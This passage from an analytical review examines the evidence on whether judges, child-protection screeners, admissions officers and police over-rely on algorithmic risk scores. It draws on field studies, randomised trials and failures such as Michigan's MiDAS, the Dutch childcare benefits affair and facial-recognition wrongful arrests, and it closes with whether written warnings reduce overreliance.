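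These are models of how a judge might behave, not observations of what the judge in Wisconsin did. The opposite problem could arise if a judge learns from the scores and applies the lesson to cases without one, as Green and Chen's participants apparently did. The two groups of cases would then look alike even though the scores had changed both. Either problem would make the trial underestimate the effect of using scores everywhere. A better trial would include many judges and randomly vary the share of cases in which each sees a score.

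### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these studies do not suggest that judges rely too heavily on scores or use them as a mental shortcut. They point to the frequent overrides, the lack of an effect in Wisconsin and the declining influence of scores in Virginia. They add that this decline should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias, although they want more studies that follow judges over time.

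The three findings don't fully support the conclusion. The cases that matter for overreliance are those in which the score was wrong and the judge had reason to doubt it, and none of the findings is specifically about those cases.

Judges can override recommendations often and still follow most of the wrong ones, and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. For example, if a judge rejects 30 of 100 recommendations and her choices are no better than random, she still follows about 14 of every 20 wrong ones.

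An average effect of zero can hide harm. A judge who changes her mind in 10 cases because of a score, 5 times for the better and 5 times for the worse, makes as many errors as before, but five people are worse off because she trusted the score. A trial can also miss small effects. With about 945 cases in each group and an outcome that occurs in 30 percent of them, it will usually detect a difference of 6 percentage points but miss one of 3.

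Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could give a strong reply to critics, who mostly fear that judges will rubber-stamp scores. A judge who did so would rarely override one. In Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations were worse than the judge's own decisions, so rubber-stamping should have led to more errors, but the trial detected no increase. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the typical judge would have done better by overriding less. If neither the override rate nor the error rate shows excessive deference, critics have to explain where the harm is.

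This reply largely rebuts the claim that judges let scores decide for them. It also shows that more scepticism is not always better, since it would probably have made most judges' decisions worse in the city Angelova and colleagues studied. But a judge can follow scores too rarely overall and still follow them in the wrong cases. The few judges who beat the score show that useful information was available in at least some of these cases, and the other judges apparently failed to use it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on judges to use such information when it allowed them to consider COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis*.

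The most direct test would be to see what judges do when a recommendation is wrong for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) came close to this with sentencing guidelines, which also turn facts about a case into a recommended decision. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommendation, making it too high or too low. Albright reports that these mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed.

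The judges could in principle have found the errors by redoing the calculation, so this is better evidence of overreliance than any count of overrides. But it doesn't show that the judges overestimated the accuracy of a forecast, because sentencing guidelines carry the authority of the legislature, and a judge may follow them out of duty without believing that they predict anything.

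## What caseworkers, police and admissions staff do with scores

Researchers can detect overreliance by counting overrides only if they know which scores were wrong. They know this for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in 2016 and 2017, because a software fault showed wrong scores to the staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on everyone involved in the case. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). In its first years it also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and screeners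 saw the highest score for any child in the case. A removal score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who did not want to send an investigator then needed a supervisor's approval.

When the software fetched records, it sometimes entered zeros in place of a family's real history, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low, and some reports received or missed the "mandatory" label by mistake. The analysis covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, all of which the law left to the screener's judgment.

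| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score qualified for the "mandatory" label, before screeners had the tool | 58% |
| Correct score qualified for the label, after screeners had the tool | 71% |
| Displayed with the label | 66% |
| Displayed with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

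Screeners declined to investigate a third of the reports labelled "mandatory", and they declined more often when the label was a mistake. They also seem to have noticed when a score was too low. Among reports that should have been labelled "mandatory", they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.

Staff did take the score into account. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but the reports it chose matched the scores more closely afterward. The supervisor rule took effect at the same time as the score, so nobody can tell how much of this change the rule caused.

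Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones. More than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Before the tool, screeners had investigated only 58 percent of the reports with the highest correct scores, so the mistaken label probably caused some investigations. Scores that are too low may be easier to notice because a long history in the file makes them look odd, while nothing in a short file stands out when the score is too high.

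The screeners' corrections seem to have been useful. When they investigated a report whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15 percent of the time for other reports in the same range.

This study is the best field evidence that people don't simply accept wrong scores, but the errors were unusual because screeners could open the same records and see the entries the software had missed. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before scores were introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who join later would do as well. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and that error is harder to spot because no entry is missing. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments failed to recognise errors of this kind.

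Screeners' departures from the score also narrowed the racial gap in investigations, according to a study of the same county by Cheng and colleagues (2022). The gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percent if the algorithm had decided alone, but was 9 percent with the screeners' decisions, as summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and removals.

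These findings are compatible, and both the screeners and the tool may deserve credit. Cheng and colleagues compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues asked what changed when screeners received it. Screeners and the tool together can produce a smaller gap than either would alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. None of these comparisons shows whether the children were safer.

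### Better decisions without following the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that measured children's safety directly. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. For a randomly selected group of families, but not for the rest, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal within two years. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

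The score had an AUC of 0.76. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, that means about 31 errors of either kind per 100 at the balanced threshold. Most of the score's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection, and it did not use the new allegation. The county trained workers not to decide by the score alone. Consulting it was voluntary, but teams recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

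Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score later had about 13 hospital admissions for injuries per 100 children, compared with 17 in the control group. The rate was 21 percent lower, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the tool had no effect. (In an August 2025 version, Grimon and Mills had reported a 29 percent difference.) An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant. The improvement was largest among the 1 percent of children with the worst records, but that group has fewer than 50 children and the researchers had not planned this analysis. The tool probably protected some children, but the evidence is fragile.

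The teams seem to have achieved this by changing which children they picked at a given score, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. In both groups, the score had almost no relationship with the decision. Investigators found injuries on about 11 of every 100 children they visited when the team had the tool, and on 6 of every 100 when it did not. The children whom teams with the tool chose not to investigate also did slightly better afterwards than those whom the other teams did not investigate.

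Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, leaving workers more time to think about what was new. The teams' notes give this some support. Teams with the tool more often mentioned custody, siblings and whether a concern was old or recent, though each increase was only about 4 percentage points. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

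A researcher who counted only how often decisions matched the score would have concluded that these workers ignored it. The trial is also evidence against overreliance, because workers who trusted the score too much would be expected to investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills add that supervisors correctly remembered that the tool only summarised history. This is a much weaker argument, because people can know a tool's limits and still defer to it.

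In the trial, when teams worked without the tool, they investigated Black children with below-average scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. This result comes from very little data. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

### What teams say when they see the number

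Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how teams react when the score appears, which hospital records cannot show. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Teams first went through the family's history and the new report and reached a view. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use the tool, and those teams looked up the score only after this step.

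If the score matched the team's view, workers said so and moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues never observed a team questioning such a score. Overreliance in these cases could go unnoticed because it would not change any decisions. For example, a team that wrongly decides not to investigate and then sees a low score has less reason to look again, and a count of overrides would not show the problem.

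Workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and one called a 12 a "very neutral number". But a middle score does not mean a 50 percent risk. Even children who scored 20 had only a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, and those who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score. The teams made much the same mistake as a judge who takes a COMPAS decile for a probability.

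When a score contradicted their judgment, teams usually looked for a fault in the score. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history or to facts such as parents' drinking, or that it left out context. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.

Some of these objections were sound, since the score did not use the current report, but others were guesses. All workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score used. Some expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although this tool did not include them. A worker who rejects a score for a mistaken reason may still be right about the child, but she is not reliably detecting the score's errors.

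High scores changed only two decisions. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but took the child's unexplained cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team wanted to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but alerted the colleagues in charge of that case after seeing a score of 20. Eiermann and colleagues connect this shift towards more intervention with results from the larger trial in the county, where teams with the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no less likely to close low-risk ones. Workers may fear missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

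Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions, and take this as confirmation that the scores rarely mattered. But they had so few reports that the margin of error is wide. Their result is consistent with a 10-point higher score going with odds of an investigation that are about 60 percent lower or almost 80 percent higher. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, scores and decisions were unrelated even when teams could not see the scores, so the lack of an association cannot show how seeing a score affects decisions. The transcripts are better evidence, although the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

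Scores change decisions in some agencies. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals of children in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. New reports of maltreatment also fell, perhaps partly because children in foster care were no longer in the homes that people had complained about. The supervisors clearly gave the score some weight, which was right if the children it ranked highest were in the most danger.

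Across many agencies, the average effect seems to be small. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) examined 121 American counties and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1 percent, with the reduction concentrated among low-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children.

### Two scores for the same applicant

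It is hard to know what child protection workers would have done with a different score, because they see facts that the score doesn't include. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem at a highly selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, yet they placed 73 percent of the applicants in different deciles. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

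If officers relied heavily on the score, they should have admitted applicants more often when they saw the higher of the two models' scores. Of the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

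Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were largely unaffected by which score officers saw. The margin of error rules out an increase in the admission rate of more than about one percentage point, but because the rate was 4 percent, a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out that officers let the score decide, but not that it had an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

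Lee and colleagues point out that even a precise estimate of zero would have two possible explanations. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it a lot of weight and sensibly treated a 6 and an 8 as about the same. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, with no cutoff.

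The officers saw one score and no sign that a second model had produced a different one. The experiment therefore does not show whether people decide differently when a system displays its uncertainty. It also does not measure overreliance, because neither score was known to be wrong and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

### Systems that staff almost never overrule

In some agencies, staff almost always leave the system's result unchanged. Lansing found, for example, that New York probation officers overrode 1 percent of recommended supervision levels. Two European systems have become the standard examples in debates about human oversight.

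From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to how the government regulated it. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The rating guides how much protection she gets. Officers reportedly left about 95 percent of the ratings unchanged. Spain has since introduced a revised version, VioGén 2.

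Low override rates are more informative than high ones, because they limit how many errors staff can have corrected. If 10 of every 100 profiles were wrong and clerks changed only 1, at least 9 wrong profiles stood. In New York, flagging only "high" scores gives the wrong answer for about 31 in 100 probationers, so officers who changed 1 recommendation in 100 must have left nearly all of these errors in place.

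That still does not prove overreliance. Most of New York's errors became visible only over the next two years, when people were or were not arrested, so officers could not have known about them in advance. Settling the question for Poland and Spain would require comparing wrong and correct results, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County.

### Why staff overrule some systems and not others

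Several differences between these workplaces might explain why some staff depart from scores much more often than others. Researchers have measured some of these differences, but not their effect on how often staff override scores.

| Possible reason | What researchers know | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Douglas County's teams took 12 minutes per report on average | Clerks and police override less because they are in a hurry |
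| Other information | Child protection staff read a new allegation that the score leaves out | This is why they depart from the score |
| Justifying an override | Allegheny's screeners needed approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation and still rejected a third | Fear of supervisors keeps clerks from changing profiles |
| Training | Douglas County gave three hours; Allegheny's screeners had worked without a score | Either made staff more willing to disagree |

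Lack of time alone is a poor explanation. Twelve minutes is not long, but some of Douglas County's discussions took only one minute, and Kentucky's judges set bail within a few minutes and still departed from about half of the recommendations for lenient bail. Lack of time could still matter in combination with other factors. For example, a clerk who must justify every change in writing may find it easier to leave the profile alone, while a team that has already discussed the case can disagree without extra work.

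The requirement to justify an override cannot be decisive by itself either, given what happened in Allegheny County. But supervisors there may have welcomed an override that saved an investigator's time. The same requirement could have a much stronger effect where a supervisor has to answer for a woman's death after an officer lowered her rating. VioGén reportedly let officers raise a rating but not lower it. If so, some ratings stood because of the rules rather than the officers' trust.

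Training is the hardest of the four to judge. Workers in both Colorado counties received some training and rarely let the score determine their decisions. But transcripts from Douglas County show that many workers there did not understand how the score worked, so their independence probably came more from confidence in their own judgment than from the training.

Access to other information is the most plausible explanation, because the systems use different data. The child protection scores use old records, so the new allegation gives staff an obvious reason to disagree. In Poland and Spain, clerks and police officers filled in a questionnaire about the person, and the system calculated its result from their answers. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger will probably give answers that produce a high rating, and then has little reason to override it. Part of the agreement between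 officers and the system would then reflect the officers' own views.

Staff who enter the data can also change the result without overriding it. A clerk who thinks a profile is wrong may go back and alter an answer, and the records would show no override. Some evidence of this hidden discretion comes from policing. Brayne and Christin (2021) observed a large urban police department and a criminal court and found, according to Lee and colleagues, that staff often resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools did come into regular use, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. If the same happened in Polish job centres, the clerks relied on the system less than the reported figure suggests.

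## Cases in which wrong scores were acted on

Unlike the override rates from Poland and Spain, audits, official inquiries and lawsuits can establish which results were wrong and who could have noticed.

Known failures differ in what people trusted. In some, staff believed a wrong result although they had, or could easily have found, evidence against it. Only these cases are automation bias in the strict sense. In others, an institution built its procedure around a score, so a high score did harm even if no employee believed it. In others still, the decision was fully automated, so no human judgement was involved that could have been biased.

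### Michigan: accusations without an accuser

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide on its own whether many recipients of unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Some of the cases went back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases.

MiDAS is notorious for having been wrong 93 percent of the time, a figure that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) itself still cited years later. The denominator is the 22,427 flagged cases that the state re-examined first. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to the union group Michigan Building Trades (2017). The final results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were less extreme:

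| How the agency had reached its fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

Eighty-five percent of the findings made by Michigan's computer system were reversed, so its positive predictive value was about 15 percent. A flag from the system might have justified a closer look at a file, but the state treated it as a decision on the case.

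A person may still owe money after a fraud finding is reversed. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. Payment records can show an overpayment, but they are poor evidence of intent.

Other reversals arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her wages average $600 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked throughout and lied about it. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that averaging had contributed to 72 percent of the reversals in cases that had involved staff.

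Those cases are the only ones in which MiDAS could have caused automation bias. An investigator who accepted averaged wages without asking when the person had worked may have trusted the computer too much or simply followed the agency's usual practice. The lower reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because investigators may have dropped weak accusations before anyone was penalised, or the computer may have referred stronger cases to them.

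An appeal was the main safeguard for people accused by the computer alone. In early 2016, the state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure alone does not show how often the system was wrong. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time.

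FOX 17 (2016) reported that some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars. After a review, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million.

### The Netherlands: reviewers who could not see the score

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. From April 2013 to November 2019, its benefits office used a model to choose which childcare and rent benefit applications staff should check by hand. The model scored each new or changed application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament. In principle, staff checked every childcare benefit application that scored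 above 0.8 and added those with the next highest scores.

The score predicted mistakes, not fraud. A parent who misunderstood a question about childcare hours could score as high as one who lied.

The employees who checked the applications knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They had to test each application against the legal requirements themselves, and not knowing the score should have kept them from anchoring on it. But they also could not notice when the model had selected someone for a bad reason. They may still have guessed that the applications they were given were suspicious, though there is no direct evidence of this.

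Selection harmed people before anyone opened their files, because the office withheld the payment or requested increase until an employee had processed the file. New applicants sometimes waited several months and could get into financial difficulty.

The outcome then depended on how strictly the office applied the law. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution, an employee could stop the childcare benefit and demand the money back. The office also lost or misfiled documents parents had sent and then wrongly reduced their benefits. Under the same rules, an office with a more accurate model would have found more real mistakes and might have ruined more families over them.

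The office used its employees' findings to retrain the model. If an employee marked an application as incorrect because the office had lost a document, the model could learn to give similar parents higher scores. Employees also reviewed some randomly selected applications, which would have limited this problem but not removed it.

Some 79,000 people had an application checked by hand after the model selected it between 2014 and 2019, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. These figures don't show how many of the 79,000 had made a mistake, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate comparable to Michigan's.

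Until October 2018, childcare benefit applicants without Dutch nationality received a higher score. The office then dropped this indicator because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also found that the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality like other Dutch citizens, which contradicts the claim in O'Sullivan's *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026) that the system penalised dual nationality.

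Outsiders had trouble finding this out. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that its earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The ministry has since conceded that the office evaluated the model's technical performance but did not think enough about its purpose and overall results until late 2019.

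The model was therefore mostly part of a harsh procedure rather than something employees trusted too much. A possible exception is that the office also passed scores to a team that assessed reports of abuse and could share them with fraud investigators. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that such investigations did not use the model, but corrected this four months later. These employees could see the score, so it might have biased them, but it is unknown whether it did.

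### Facial recognition: police who believed a match

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database and returns the most similar faces. A similarity score is the software's measure of how alike two images are. It is not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit's face was among them.

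Suppose a database contains 10 million people, and the software wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in a million. A search will produce about 10 matches to innocent people. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, about 1 match in 11 is correct. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is wrong, however high its score.

Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, count 14 people in the United States who are publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on a false match. One is Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint for bank fraud committed in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited.

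The match came from the police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case. They had run photographs from fake IDs through their software, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also included surveillance photographs of the suspect, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The person pictured on a fake ID may not be the person using it, as Fargo's police chief pointed out, so even a correct match would have been weak evidence against Lipps.

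A detective then compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the culprit (Tom's Hardware, *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*). Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. When Fargo police met her and her lawyer in December, her bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she was freed on Christmas Eve after more than five months in custody. The Jerusalem Post notes that the dismissal was "without prejudice", which means that prosecutors could charge her again.

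West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody because they considered the evidence insufficient, so the software's output did not make the arrest inevitable. Fargo's police chief at first defended his department's safeguards, then admitted mistakes and banned the use of other departments' facial recognition.

The detective's comparison added little independent evidence, because the software had picked Lipps out for her resemblance to the photograph. She would be expected to look like the person in it whether or not she was guilty. Photo line-ups have the same weakness. If police place a match among pictures of people who look less like the suspect, a witness will tend to choose the match. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

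Police could have checked the matches better by using facts unrelated to the face, such as where the person was at the time, other leads or forensic results. In New Jersey, police did not wait for the DNA and fingerprint analysis that would have pointed away from Nijeer Parks. Visible physical differences were also warning signs. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not visibly pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

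These are the clearest cases of automation bias in this section. Department policies and official disclaimers warned officers that a match was not sufficient grounds for an arrest, yet many made arrests despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. But officers also relied on their own judgement and that of their witnesses, which the match had already biased. An officer who says that he never relied on the software alone may be telling the truth, even if the match is what made him confident.

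A match can also seem more certain as people pass it on. Maryland police wrongly suspected Kimberlee Williams of bank fraud after a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" and was a suspect in the first county's investigation. Without being told that the match came from software, they could hardly take the software's error rate into account. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

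### Illinois: scores too extreme to believe

A wrong score can also destroy trust. *The Number That Knocks* (17sog, 2026), drawing on reporting by the *Chicago Tribune*, describes Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that the child protection agency in Illinois bought in 2016. It scored children from 1 to 100 for their probability of death or serious injury. More than 4,100 children received a probability of at least 90 percent, and 369 children under the age of nine received 100 percent. Several children whose deaths made headlines had not been rated as high-risk. The agency's director ended the programme in December 2017, saying that it was not predicting the cases that mattered.

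These probabilities were clearly wrong, even without a validation study. If they had been right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury. The missed deaths suggest that the tool did not rank children usefully either, though a few notorious cases are weak evidence about how it ranked thousands of children.

Los Angeles County abandoned a child protection tool after concluding that it could not respond to so many alerts. In a pilot completed in 2014, the tool correctly identified 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives, so about 4 percent of its alerts were correct. The county later tested a different model, reported improvements in child safety and decided to expand that model's use.

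The agencies in Illinois and Los Angeles noticed the problem because the tools produced too many alarming results for anyone to act on. A tool that had flagged 40 children in Illinois at 60 percent might have been just as inaccurate and stayed in use much longer. People are therefore probably most likely to overtrust scores that are wrong but plausible, such as a match to a woman who looks like the suspect.

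### Failures that come to light

These cases cannot show how common overreliance is, because they became known only after something had gone wrong. There are 14 known wrongful arrests, but the total number of arrests police have made after facial recognition searches is unknown. If it were 100, the error rate would be far higher than if it were 100,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also likely to be higher than 14, because some innocent people cannot prove where they were. Lipps had bank records, but someone who spent the day at home alone might be convicted, and the case would then be counted as a success for the software.

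A collection of scandals will also make staff look more credulous than they are, because an error that an employee catches rarely leads to a lawsuit or an inquiry. In Allegheny County, for example, call screeners corrected many of the wrong scores that a software fault had displayed.

Michigan is partly an exception, because the state re-examined tens of thousands of cases whether or not the people affected had complained. Its reversal rates cover nearly all the fraud findings from that period, but only for one badly designed system.

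Sweden suspended a system for profiling benefit fraud in November 2025 after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). This is evidence of unfair selection, but it does not establish whether the officials who received the flags believed them, so it is not evidence of automation bias.

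### The call for a ban

Amnesty International considers such failures typical. In *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), it calls on states to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, even where a person makes the final decision. *Automating Suspicion* draws on the organisation's earlier investigations and 133 scientific publications.

Amnesty gives three reasons why human review is not enough. By the time a reviewer sees the file, people have already been treated differently because of profiling, as happened to Dutch parents whose payments stopped. Checking some groups more than others uncovers more violations among them, which then seems to confirm the profile. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias. Only this last reason depends on people trusting scores too much, so evidence that officials often override scores would not refute Amnesty's position.

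Amnesty goes further than the evidence when it argues that a simple correlation is no meaningful guide to how likely a person is to break a rule. The validation studies discussed earlier found that many scores predict considerably better than chance, even if most of the people they flag are false positives. Amnesty has a stronger argument that predicting better than random selection does not justify treating people as suspects.

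Supporters of profiling argue that officials have to choose whom to check anyway, and that a model makes the choice more consistent and objective. The Dutch affair gives this argument some support, because employees also selected people by nationality without the model, so switching it off would not have ended the discrimination. In 2013 the benefits office requested monthly lists of applicants' nationalities to look for unusual activity. In two fraud investigations, it obtained data on all applicants of a particular nationality. The data protection authority also judged the use of nationality in these investigations discriminatory.

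People make errors when they select applications, but that does not show that a model makes fewer. An agency could test this by checking some applications that the model chose, some that employees chose and some drawn at random, and comparing how many contained mistakes. If the Dutch scores were well calibrated, about 5 of 100 random applications would have contained mistakes, compared with more than 80 of 100 with scores above 0.8. Even such a large advantage would not settle the dispute, because under the rules of the time a family could lose its benefit over any mistake that staff found.

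## Whether warnings, training and required human review reduce overreliance

Amnesty wants to ban risk profiling even where a person makes the final decision. Courts and legislators have mostly kept risk scores and tried to make people use them more carefully through written warnings, training or a reviewer who can reject the result.

Making people follow scores less often is not enough. Suppose a reviewer checks yes-or-no results, of which a share e is wrong. She corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses a share f of the right ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her review beats following every result only when

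e × c > (1 − e) × f.

If 10 of 100 results are wrong and a reviewer corrects half of them, her review improves overall accuracy only if she reverses fewer than 5 of the 90 correct results. A remedy that only makes her more suspicious leads her to reverse more correct results as well as more wrong ones, which can easily do more harm than good when the score is accurate.

### Written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that judges should never consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court disagreed, but *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that neither the trial court nor the defendant knew how the score was calculated.

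The court did set conditions, according to the text of the ruling on FindLaw. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning with five cautions:

- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
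- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the scores for Wisconsin's population.
- The developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, but none of them includes the score's error rate. The justices may not have known it. One of them wrote in a separate opinion that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers.

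The trial judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, which had only reinforced other findings. The Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but people are bad at judging what influenced them. In Green and Chen's experiments, for example, participants did not seem to notice that a score had changed how much weight they gave to risk. Another justice insisted that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. An appeal court could hardly tell from a transcript which of the two a judge had done.

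Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested Wisconsin's warning on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants judged 50 past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, the warning changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. It also didn't help them identify the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warning into plain language and adding that the machine's predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference.

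This does not prove that people ignore warnings, because they may have relied on the machine predictions too little for a warning to make much difference. In the earlier experiments by Grgić-Hlača and Fogliato and their colleagues, such predictions rarely changed people's yes-or-no answers.

A stronger warning had a worse effect. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined striking graphics with feedback and a reward for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but they mainly rejected advice that was closer to the truth.

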